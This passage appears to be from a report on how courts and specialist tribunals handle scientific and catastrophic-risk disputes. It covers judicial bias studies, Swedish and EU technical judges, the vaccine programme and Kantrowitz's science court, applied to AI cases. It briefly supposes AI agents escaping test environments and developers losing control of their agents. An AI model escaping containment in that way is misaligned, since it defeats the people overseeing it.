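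For about a decade the course had more applicants than places, and the organisers admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly a matter of luck. Ash and colleagues compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with the decisions of judges on the same court who attended in other years. They used about 200,000 appeals and a million criminal sentences.

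After the course, appeals judges voted against labour and environmental agencies about 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was smaller for drug crimes, possibly because Friedman often began his teaching by arguing for legalising drugs.

The judges also used more economic language in their opinions, at least for a few years, but they did not use more statistical language and may have used less. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who attended, thanked the organisers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". Even so, judges in general seem to have learned economic concepts more than the field's methods for testing evidence, which they would need to assess a safety study.

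The size of these effects is uncertain. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes on agencies were already changing before the course, so some judges may have applied because their views were shifting. The effect on those votes also disappears when courts and years with more cases are given more weight. Cao found that in the trial courts, a judge's law school predicted the use of economic language, but courses taken after appointment did not.

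Estimates of the course's wider influence have also shrunk. Crooked Timber's *Law and Economics* (2018) quotes an early draft that attributed 28 to 42 percent of the rise in judicial conservatism to the course. Ash and colleagues' later version puts the figure at about 10 percent. They start from a cautious estimate that the course made judges 5 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively in economic cases. About 40 percent of appeals judges attended, so the course would explain 2 points of a 20-point rise.

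These results don't prove that the course made the judges worse. The judges may previously have been too lenient with agencies, and the course may have taught them to spot regulations whose costs exceeded their benefits. Together with Baye and Wright's finding about antitrust appeals, the results suggest that training can make judges more competent and also change which side tends to win.

Ash and colleagues think the course persuaded judges because respected academics taught a rigorous subject, and that judges would have seen through crude advocacy. Posner hopes more judges will learn science, but science courses could sway them in the same way. Suppose AI companies paid for an accurate course on machine learning that dealt mostly with medical discoveries, and a safety campaign paid for an equally accurate one about AI agents that escaped their test environments. Judges might learn the technology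 well from either course but leave with different instincts about whether to grant an injunction. Organisers could reduce this danger by disclosing who paid and by inviting critics to help choose the topics.

### The president who appointed the judge

Most research on judges' backgrounds uses a cruder measure, the party of the president who appointed them. In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (1997), the legal scholar Richard Revesz applied this measure to the court on which Bazelon and Leventhal had served. Schroeder (2002), a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that Revesz had analysed 250 cases involving the EPA from 1970 to 1994 and had called the differences over whether the agency had justified its decisions "staggering".

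*The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) examined whether federal appeals judges called agencies' decisions arbitrary in 653 cases from 1996 to 2006. The cases involved the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Miles and Sunstein generally classed an agency's decision as liberal if a company challenged it and conservative if an environmental group or a union did.

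*Judging NEPA*, a study by Austin, Carter and colleagues for the Environmental Law Institute, covers 325 cases from 2001 to mid-2004 under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that opponents of the colliders and the Cassini probe relied on. The table groups results for panels of judges by the party that appointed the majority.

| Result | Democratic appointees | Republican appointees |
|---|---|---|
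| Panels reversing the EPA when industry sued, 1970–1994 | 2–13% | 54–89% |
| Votes to uphold liberal agency decisions, 1996–2006 | 72% | 58% |
| Votes to uphold conservative agency decisions, 1996–2006 | 55% | 72% |
| Trial judges ruling for environmental plaintiffs, 2001–2004 | just under 60% | 28% |
| Appeals panels ruling for environmental plaintiffs, 2001–2004 | 58% | 10% |

The gaps differ greatly in size, partly because the researchers studied different courts and questions. The figures for individual votes are a better guide to how courts ordinarily review agencies than the most extreme figures for panels.

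Revesz found that the party of a judge's colleagues affected the judge's vote more than the judge's own party did. Sunstein and Miles (2009) report a similar pattern in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*. Panels of three Democratic appointees upheld liberal decisions 43 percentage points more often than conservative ones, while all-Republican panels upheld liberal decisions 29 points less often than conservative ones. The differences were much smaller on mixed panels, perhaps because one judge could point out weaknesses in an argument the other two liked.

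Revesz also found that ideological voting was more common in cases that the Supreme Court was less likely to review, such as challenges to an agency's procedure. This counts against Bazelon's view that judges could check procedure more safely than science. A judge may not need to know chemistry to decide whether the EPA allowed enough time for comments, but still has to decide how much time is enough.

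Judges may not notice that their politics affects their decisions. Schroeder distinguishes a judge who picks a winner and then looks for legal arguments from one who sincerely finds the preferred side's arguments more convincing. He cites an experiment in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the evidence less convincing than women who drank little, while men's habits made no difference. A judge who distrusts regulators could likewise see flaws in a study of lead in the blood that another judge would excuse. Legal tests that depend on words like "reasonable" give both judges room to follow their impressions.

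There are good reasons not to exaggerate the effect. Cohen (2024) discusses the argument that party is mostly irrelevant because judges agree in most cases, which is associated with Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, both former chief judges of the D.C. Circuit. Wald also accepted that a judge's politics would influence decisions, "however subtly or unconsciously". Both views can be true, because politics can matter in close cases and most cases are not close. But agreement is weak evidence that politics is absent, because Revesz's results suggest that judges often go along with their colleagues.

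Defenders of either group can also say that their judges are just applying the law. For example, if agencies' liberal decisions broke the law more often, a fair judge would strike down more of them. Sunstein and Miles doubted this after reading the cases, but vote counts cannot rule it out. Even if one group is just applying the law, the other must be getting many cases wrong.

Later research suggests the effect depends on the subject and who is in power. *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation* examines 15 years of cases under the National Environmental Policy Act and finds that party mattered most when the president's policies conflicted with the act's environmental goals. Adelman and Glicksman (2020) describe rulings that moved policy towards the centre and closer to what Congress had written. The legal scholar Peter Appel notes earlier evidence that the pattern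 may not hold in every kind of environmental case.

Sunstein and Miles also cite research that found no significant effect of political party in cases about standing and punitive damages, both important in lawsuits over catastrophic risk. The same research found no effect in criminal appeals, but World Commerce Review's *The influence of politics on circuit court decisions* reports one. Across six kinds of dispute between a weaker and a stronger side, it reports that the weaker side's success rate is 55 percent above the baseline when an all-Democratic panel replaces an all-Republican one. The research may therefore have found no effect on standing because its sample was small.

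A judge's party may predict little about how they rule in AI cases. Researchers usually treat a vote for tighter regulation as liberal, but Florida's Republican attorney general is asking for some of the strictest limits on an AI developer. Republican appointees who dislike regulation may still sympathise with parents who want ChatGPT kept away from their children.

A judge's career may not be a much better guide. Sunstein and Miles compared how often Supreme Court justices accepted agencies' readings of statutes between 1989 and 2005. Breyer accepted them most often, 82 percent of the time, which fits his trust in expert administrators. Antonin Scalia accepted them least often, 52 percent of the time, though he too had been a professor of administrative law. The samples were small, but it would be hard to predict both figures from their shared specialty.

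Miles and Sunstein thought their results were a good reason to consider reviewing agencies' decisions less strictly. Strauss replied that political differences among judges are inevitable, and that the rules on reviewing agencies may only reveal these differences rather than cause them. Sunstein and Miles later conceded that less strict review would also protect more arbitrary agency decisions.

An unsympathetic panel may only delay a safety rule. Schroeder describes research on 61 rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. In about 80 percent of cases, the agency eventually carried out its original policy, with small changes or by equally effective means. Delaying a rule on lead in petrol causes more illness, but a delayed rule meant to stop a single irreversible accident might arrive too late to be of any use.

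### Experiments on judges' reasoning

Judges of every background are prone to some of the same errors. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) reports how 167 federal magistrate judges answered short written problems.

In one problem, the judges decided how much to award a badly injured man. Some first ruled on a request to dismiss the case, which argued that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit. The request was plainly groundless, but judges who had considered it awarded an average of $882,000, while the others awarded $1,249,000. Psychologists call this anchoring, the influence of a number that a person has just considered.

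Anchoring could be worse in a case about catastrophic risk. A judge has some idea from earlier cases what a serious injury is worth, but has no such experience to draw on when estimating the chance that the world will end. A figure that does not measure that chance, such as the 1 in 10⁴⁰ from the white dwarf calculation, could therefore sway the judge's estimate.

The researchers also tested for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Judges read about a lawsuit, learned how the appeal had ended, and then said which of three outcomes had been most likely beforehand. They tended to choose whichever outcome they had been told. The same tendency could lead judges to see a developer's reasonable precautions as careless after an accident, or to dismiss a real danger after years without one.

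Another problem tested how the judges handled probabilities. In it, a barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures someone. Workers secure barrels carelessly one time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel has a 90 percent chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one has a 1 percent chance. The judges had to estimate the chance that the workers had been careless with this barrel.

In a million barrels, about 1,000 would be carelessly secured and 900 of those would break loose. Of the 999,000 properly secured barrels, 9,990 would break loose. The chance that a loose barrel was carelessly secured is therefore 900 out of 10,890, or about 8 percent. Around 40 percent of the judges chose the correct range, from 0 to 25 percent, but about as many chose a range above 75 percent. A judge who makes this mistake could misread alarms from a system that warns of dangerous behaviour by AI agents.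 If such behaviour is rare, even a system that catches 90 percent of it may produce mostly false alarms.

Judges probably do better in court than in these experiments, because they have more time and a lawyer can correct the arithmetic. They also largely resisted hindsight in later experiments by the same researchers, in which they decided whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. Learning that the search had turned up evidence made little difference. The law on police searches is detailed and familiar, which may have helped. Judges have no comparable rules for deciding whether a laboratory should have foreseen an unprecedented disaster.

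Specialist judges did not do much better. In a 2006 study, the researchers asked bankruptcy judges to set a new interest rate on a debt, a familiar task in their courts. Judges who saw the original rate, which was legally irrelevant, set higher rates than those who did not. The bankruptcy judges resisted some other distractions, such as an apology from the debtor. In 2009 the researchers reported that administrative law judges, who hear disputes inside government agencies, made errors much like those of generalist judges.

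Specialists may still understand the law and the usual facts of their field better, but these problems were not designed to measure that. The judges in these experiments also specialised in areas of law, so their results do not show how an engineer or a physicist would perform as a judge.

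## Specialist courts, technical judges and other reforms

Sweden has had technical judges since 1918, when it set up special courts for disputes over rivers and lakes. Five land and environment courts now decide whether companies may open or expand mines, ports, airports and large factories. Sundberg (2018), then head of the court that hears their appeals, explains that four people decide an application: a legally trained judge, a technical judge and two outside experts. Their votes count equally, but the legally trained judge breaks a tie.

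The government appoints technical judges until retirement, on the same terms as other judges. Schultz (2019), a technical judge, says the main requirements are a good scientific or technical education, long experience and familiarity with legal procedure. Industry and public agencies nominate the outside experts, who join individual cases. Either side can challenge any of the four for bias, and a different judge rules on the challenge, according to the Swedish answers in *The role of science in environmental adjudication* (2019), a survey by EUFJE, a European association of environmental judges.

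Swedish law also makes the panel's job easier. The company must prove that its project will not harm people or the environment, and it can lose if too much remains uncertain. The court can ask its own questions instead of relying on the parties' arguments. When the mining company Boliden wanted to expand its mine at Garpenberg, the court asked public agencies whether the application covered everything relevant, invited comments and held a hearing near the mine. Boliden got its permit after about a year.

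It is hard to tell whether technical judges make better or faster decisions. Courts usually measure quality by how often a higher court reverses a ruling, but in Sundberg's experience the Swedish Supreme Court never agrees to hear a technical question. A low reversal rate could therefore mean either that the panels are good at science or that no higher court checks their science. Growth Analysis' *Land and Environment Courts and the County Environmental Permit Offices*, a Swedish government evaluation, found no evidence that creating the present courts in 2011 changed how long permits for mines and quarries take. But the earlier courts also had technical judges, so this does not show whether such judges save time.

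Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025) reports an official Swedish proposal to shorten the permit process by moving some first decisions from the courts to a national permit agency, which would start work in July 2027. The Swedish government's draft law, *Ny myndighet för miljöprövning* (2026), would keep the courts as the default place to apply but let the government assign some kinds of permit to the new agency. Lindahl's *A reformed environmental law* describes a separate proposal to make the specialist appeal court the final court for many cases, which would leave even less outside review.

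### India and the patent courts

India's National Green Tribunal, created by a 2010 law, hears civil cases about the environment. At least one judge and one expert hear each case, and both vote. An expert can qualify with an advanced scientific or engineering degree and 15 years' experience, or with 15 years in administration, five of them on environmental matters. A career official with no scientific training can therefore serve as an expert. The law calls for at least ten experts and ten judges, but the tribunal has usually had far fewer.

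The tribunal relies heavily on outside committees even though it has expert members. In 2022 India's Supreme Court sent a case back because the tribunal had left the main questions to a committee instead of deciding them itself. The tribunal's reliance on committees is understandable, since a few experts cannot cover every subject from landfill to river ecology, but it gives the real decision to people whom the parties may never question. According to a UN Environment Programme guide, specialist environmental courts are widely viewed as successful. However, the guide draws largely on the opinions of leaders in the field, and people who run such courts are likely to favour them.

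The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and covers most EU countries, has a better way to match experts to cases. It keeps a pool of technical judges sorted by field, so a chemist can hear a dispute about a drug. When one of its central divisions decides whether a patent is valid, a technical judge votes alongside two legally trained judges. On appeal, two technical judges sit with three legal ones. Most of the technical judges work part-time, and many are practising patent attorneys. They may not sit in a case on which they have advised, but they still earn their living from the industry whose disputes they decide.

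The court aims to hold its final hearing in a case within about a year. It is too new to have a long record of reversals, but experience with patents elsewhere is discouraging. In 2008, the legal scholar David Schwartz found that American trial judges who had interpreted many patents were reversed about as often as judges who had interpreted few, so practice did not obviously make them more accurate. But the reversals may reflect inconsistency in the appeals court, and the finding doesn't show how judges trained as scientists would perform.

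A pool like the European one would help with catastrophic risks, because a court could call on a virologist for one case and a physicist for the next. It would work less well when the main question is new to everybody. A patent judge can compare an invention with earlier ones, but a judge in a case about losing control of AI might have no similar event to study.

### The vaccine programme

Lawyers can also specialise. In 1986 Congress, worried that lawsuits would drive manufacturers out of the vaccine business, created a programme to compensate people injured by vaccines, funded by a tax on each dose. Eight lawyers called special masters decide the claims without a jury. The judges of a federal court in Washington appoint them for four-year terms. The Department of Health and Human Services defends against the claims.

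A claimant whose injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants have to show that it probably did. The programme normally pays for a claimant's lawyers and experts even if the claim fails, provided the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The collider's opponents, who had no lawyer, would have benefited from a similar rule.

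From 2002, more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. The special masters chose six test cases. Three were about the combined effect of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and three were about thimerosal alone. The first three cases produced thousands of pages of testimony and more than 900 medical articles.

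One theory depended on a Dublin laboratory that reported finding measles virus in the intestines of autistic children. Measles virus carries its genes as RNA, and the laboratory's test could detect RNA only after technicians had converted it into DNA. Stephen Bustin, a molecular biologist who testified for the government, examined the laboratory's records and found positive results from samples in which the technicians had skipped that step, so the test must have been detecting DNA contamination. Special Master George Hastings found this argument convincing and rejected the claim of Michelle Cedillo's family in 2009. He and two other special masters had rejected the other five claims by the end of 2010, and higher courts upheld the rulings that the families appealed.

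Hastings was not a scientist, but he had years of experience with medical evidence and enough time to examine how a result was produced. In experiments, ordinary judges had missed a study's lack of a control group. The special masters also had extensive research from several countries comparing children who received the vaccines with children who did not.

Congress set the programme a target of 240 days per claim, but in 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. The rulings also did not end the wider dispute. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025 and said that July that he would fix the programme. A secretary can propose adding an injury to the official list, which would spare claimants from proving to a special master what caused it. A specialist tribunal may therefore have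 to apply a list that politicians control, however carefully it decides the science.

### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, wanted scientists to settle the factual part of a public dispute before politicians decided what to do. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces the idea to an article of 1967. Kantrowitz made three demands: separate the scientific question from the moral and political ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the result. In 1975 he added cross-examination. President Ford's administration then set up a task force under him, which published a procedure in 1976:

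1. Each side writes down the facts on which its case depends, with its evidence.
2. A referee asks the other side which of these it accepts. Whatever both sides accept goes straight into the report.
3. Scientists on each side argue about the remaining claims in public and question each other.
4. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields reports on each disputed claim, and says where nobody knows enough to decide.

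The science court's report would have no legal force. The court's inventor stressed in *Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 1977) that it would not recommend any public action. For example, it would tell officials whether saccharin causes cancer and leave them to decide whether to ban it.

Critics doubted that anyone could divide a dispute so neatly. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions matter already depends on political values. Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, supported testing the court but noted that scientists often build models with numbers that nobody knows, and that whoever fills in those numbers is deciding how to act under uncertainty. American nuclear regulators, for example, entered zero for leaks of buried waste. That figure looked like a fact but depended on a judgment about which dangers to disregard.

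Kantrowitz defined a scientific fact narrowly, as the result, or expected result, of an experiment or an observation of nature, and left everything else to politicians. Martin would add a requirement to label every assumption and show how it affects the conclusion. This deals with most of the difficulty in a model of a dam, but less of it in a case about extinction, where the assumptions may determine nearly the whole answer and no experiment can check it.

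The sociologist Allan Mazur, who served on the task force, tested the separation in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes how he refereed between two scientists, Marino and Becker, who thought the lines' electric and magnetic fields were dangerous, and four who did not. Marino and Becker began with claims such as that the fields "can cause biological effects". Their opponents replied that nobody could ever refute this, since it would mean ruling out every possible effect. Marino and Becker then named the type of line, a five-year period and specific measurements such as blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the four opponents found the new claims clear enough to deny.

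The exchange also showed that the critics had misunderstood one opponent, who had never said that such effects were impossible. The two sides had been arguing for three years with almost no direct contact. Such clarification would have helped in the argument over cosmic rays and the collider.

Mazur later called the objection about facts and values a "red herring", which is too strong. The experiment showed that a referee can remove obvious policy preferences from a list of claims, but it didn't answer Casper's complaint, which was about who writes the list. In *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993), which looks back on this and other small trials, he also found that a few disagreements remained at the end and that in every case existing data could not resolve them. He therefore suggested dropping the panel of judges and keeping the referee. For a catastrophic risk, the most valuable result of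 the procedure might be a list of what both sides accept and what nobody knows.

### Why nobody adopted it

After the exchange about power lines had separated out the factual claims, Mazur could not get the experts to debate them. Those who thought the lines were safe refused, some because a public hearing might give their critics more credibility. In every trial, Mazur noticed that only the side losing the political fight wanted a hearing. An AI developer that can already train models without a permit would likewise have little reason to volunteer for a hearing.

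The most serious attempt to use a science court was in Minnesota. Two electricity cooperatives were building a power line more than 400 miles long from a power station in North Dakota, with towers about 180 feet high. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) reports that farmers objected to the loss of land, the danger to crop-spraying planes and possible harm to health. A state agency rejected the health claims, and the state's supreme court upheld its decision. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court.

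Many protesters liked the idea. A December 1977 newsletter in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* collection carried articles calling for a science court and a halt to construction. But Perpich's court would have considered only health and safety. According to the magazine *Rain*, more than 6,500 people gathered in spring 1978 to demand that the court also consider whether the state needed the line, and that construction stop while it heard evidence. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the plan was dropped. Protesters later toppled sixteen towers, and the line went into service in August 1979.

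The farmers' demand for a halt was reasonable, because the science court could not issue an injunction and a panel has much less influence if it reports on a danger after the line is finished. Their other demand shows the limits of the approach, because a finding that the line was harmless would not have addressed a farmer's objection to losing a field. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from the dispute that such a court could help with narrow regulatory questions that divide scientists, but not once the controversy had reached the public.

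The proposal failed because of national politics. About 250 people attended a meeting on it in September 1976, where the anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic, came round to supporting a trial run. Leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed one by January 1977. Jimmy Carter then replaced Ford as president, and his administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz thought politicians did not want an institution they might be unable to control. He did claim two smaller successes. In one, medical advice on routine breast X-rays for women under 50 changed after the threat of a science court brought the experts together.

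People still propose ways to improve on the idea. Jurs would have Congress create a federal court for the most complex scientific cases, with expert judges who could issue binding rulings. The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would instead include ordinary citizens. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk rejects the separation of facts from policy. In this court, scientists would argue for two competing policies, and a randomly chosen jury would pick one. Pamuk cites the Obama administration's pause on research with lethal pathogens as a decision that needed more public debate. The government lifted the pause three years later without much explanation. A citizen jury could make officials give reasons for such a decision, but a choice between two fixed policies might exclude a sensible compromise, such as allowing the research only in the most secure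 laboratories.

### Courts that belong to their field

A specialist court can come to share the outlook of the people it judges, which political scientists call capture. In 1910 Congress created a Commerce Court to review railway regulation. Critics soon accused it of favouring the railways, and the Senate removed one of its judges, Robert Archbald, for making private business deals with companies that had cases before him. Congress abolished the court in 1913.

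Capture of a specialist court rarely requires crude methods. Since 1982 a single court has heard almost all American patent appeals, and the economists Matthew Henry and John Turner found that judges declared patents invalid much less often after it opened. Judges who spend their days on patents may come to value them more. Earlier courts may also have been too hostile to patents, and the specialists may have corrected this. A generalist court is harder to capture because no single industry appears before it often enough, or cares enough about its appointments, to influence it.

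The danger of biased technical judges is greatest in small fields. Richard Talbott, a critic of the science court, pointed out that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute had probably already taken a side. Kantrowitz's solution was to use judges from neighbouring disciplines. For a collider, that might mean astronomers and statisticians whose careers do not depend on accelerators. For AI, a court could use specialists in computer security, aviation safety and industrial control, who know how complicated systems fail but have no stake in a developer. Judges from outside the field would need longer to learn the subject and might miss something obvious to an insider.

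Sweden protects against bias differently, by taking nominations from both industry and public agencies. This works if both have their own experts, as they usually do for mines. No comparable body of physicists opposed the Large Hadron Collider, and outside experts are similarly scarce in frontier AI. Giving safety campaigners half the seats would introduce a different bias without producing a neutral member.

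How much power the experts have therefore matters as much as who they are. One technical judge on a panel of three can explain a flawed safety test to the two legal judges, who can outvote a colleague with a professional loyalty to the field. A panel made up only of insiders lacks this check. Legal judges provide it only if they understand enough to disagree, so they still need training even when they sit with a technical judge.

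### Training and standing advisers

Posner wanted lawyers and judges to be comfortable with science, and courts have several ways to help them learn it without changing who decides cases. Sweden's judicial academy offered ten courses on environmental law in 2017, with about 200 participants (EUFJE 2018). Technical judges can also lead training inside the courts, and a generalist judge who works beside an engineer for years picks up habits that no course can teach. In Britain, scientists and judges together write short guides for judges, which the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh have published since 2017. The first two covered DNA analysis and identifying people by how they walk.

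Narrow guides are easier to keep neutral than surveys of a whole field. An American judicial agency withdrew one such survey, a chapter on climate, under pressure from litigants. An economics course for federal judges appears to have changed how they voted, so a course on AI safety would need to be taught by both developers and their critics.

Legal preparation for AI has so far concentrated on problems other than catastrophic risk. In August 2025 the committee that drafts American federal evidence rules asked for comments on a proposed rule for machine-generated evidence. If a party offered an AI system's output without an expert to explain it, the output would have to meet the same standard of reliability as an expert's opinion. The rule would be useful in a case that relies on a computer's analysis of a crash, but it would not help a judge decide whether a developer can contain its AI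 agents.

Judges could keep a standing panel of advisers to consult during cases. English shipping courts have long done this with senior mariners from Trinity House, the lighthouse authority. The mariners sit beside the judge and answer questions about seamanship, but they do not vote. In 2004 the Court of Appeal said that judges should show the parties the advice and let them respond, which removes the main objection to private advisers. A similar panel for emerging technologies could be ready within days, whereas the scientists appointed in the American breast implant litigation took about two years to report. Its members would be chosen before anyone knew which company would be sued, so it would be harder to pick them for their views on the case.

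Martin thought officials were more likely to accept better procedures inside existing institutions than a grand new court. An agency could use a referee to list agreed and disputed facts before it approved a dangerous experiment. A judge who later reviewed the approval could then use the list to see if the agency had ignored a disputed point, even without a scientific background.

### Which failure each reform would fix

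Expertise is only one of the things that courts lack in these cases, and some of the other gaps need a legislature.

| Failure | Reform that could help | What it would not fix |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misses a flaw in a study | Training, or a technical judge | Missing data |
| Experts talk past each other | A referee who lists agreed and disputed facts | A side that refuses to take part |
| The challenger cannot afford experts | Public funding, as in the vaccine programme | A shortage of independent experts |
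| The danger may arrive before the judgment | A power to pause the work, with advisers ready | Developers outside the court's reach |
| Nobody has standing | A broader rule on who may sue, where the constitution allows it | A weak scientific case |
| The developer has broken no rule | A licensing or safety statute | Poor decisions by the licensing body |

Tamlyn Hunt's suit against OpenAI would probably have failed even before judges with technical expertise, because the obstacle was Hunt's standing to sue. A technical judge would be more useful in Florida's case, where the state can sue and the court may have to decide whether OpenAI's tests were adequate.

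Swedish technical judges can review a proposed mine before digging starts because the law requires the company to apply for a permit and prove that it should get one. An environmental association can take part if it has been active in Sweden for three years and either has at least 100 members or can show public support in another way. An American court with technical judges would have no permit application from an AI developer to review.
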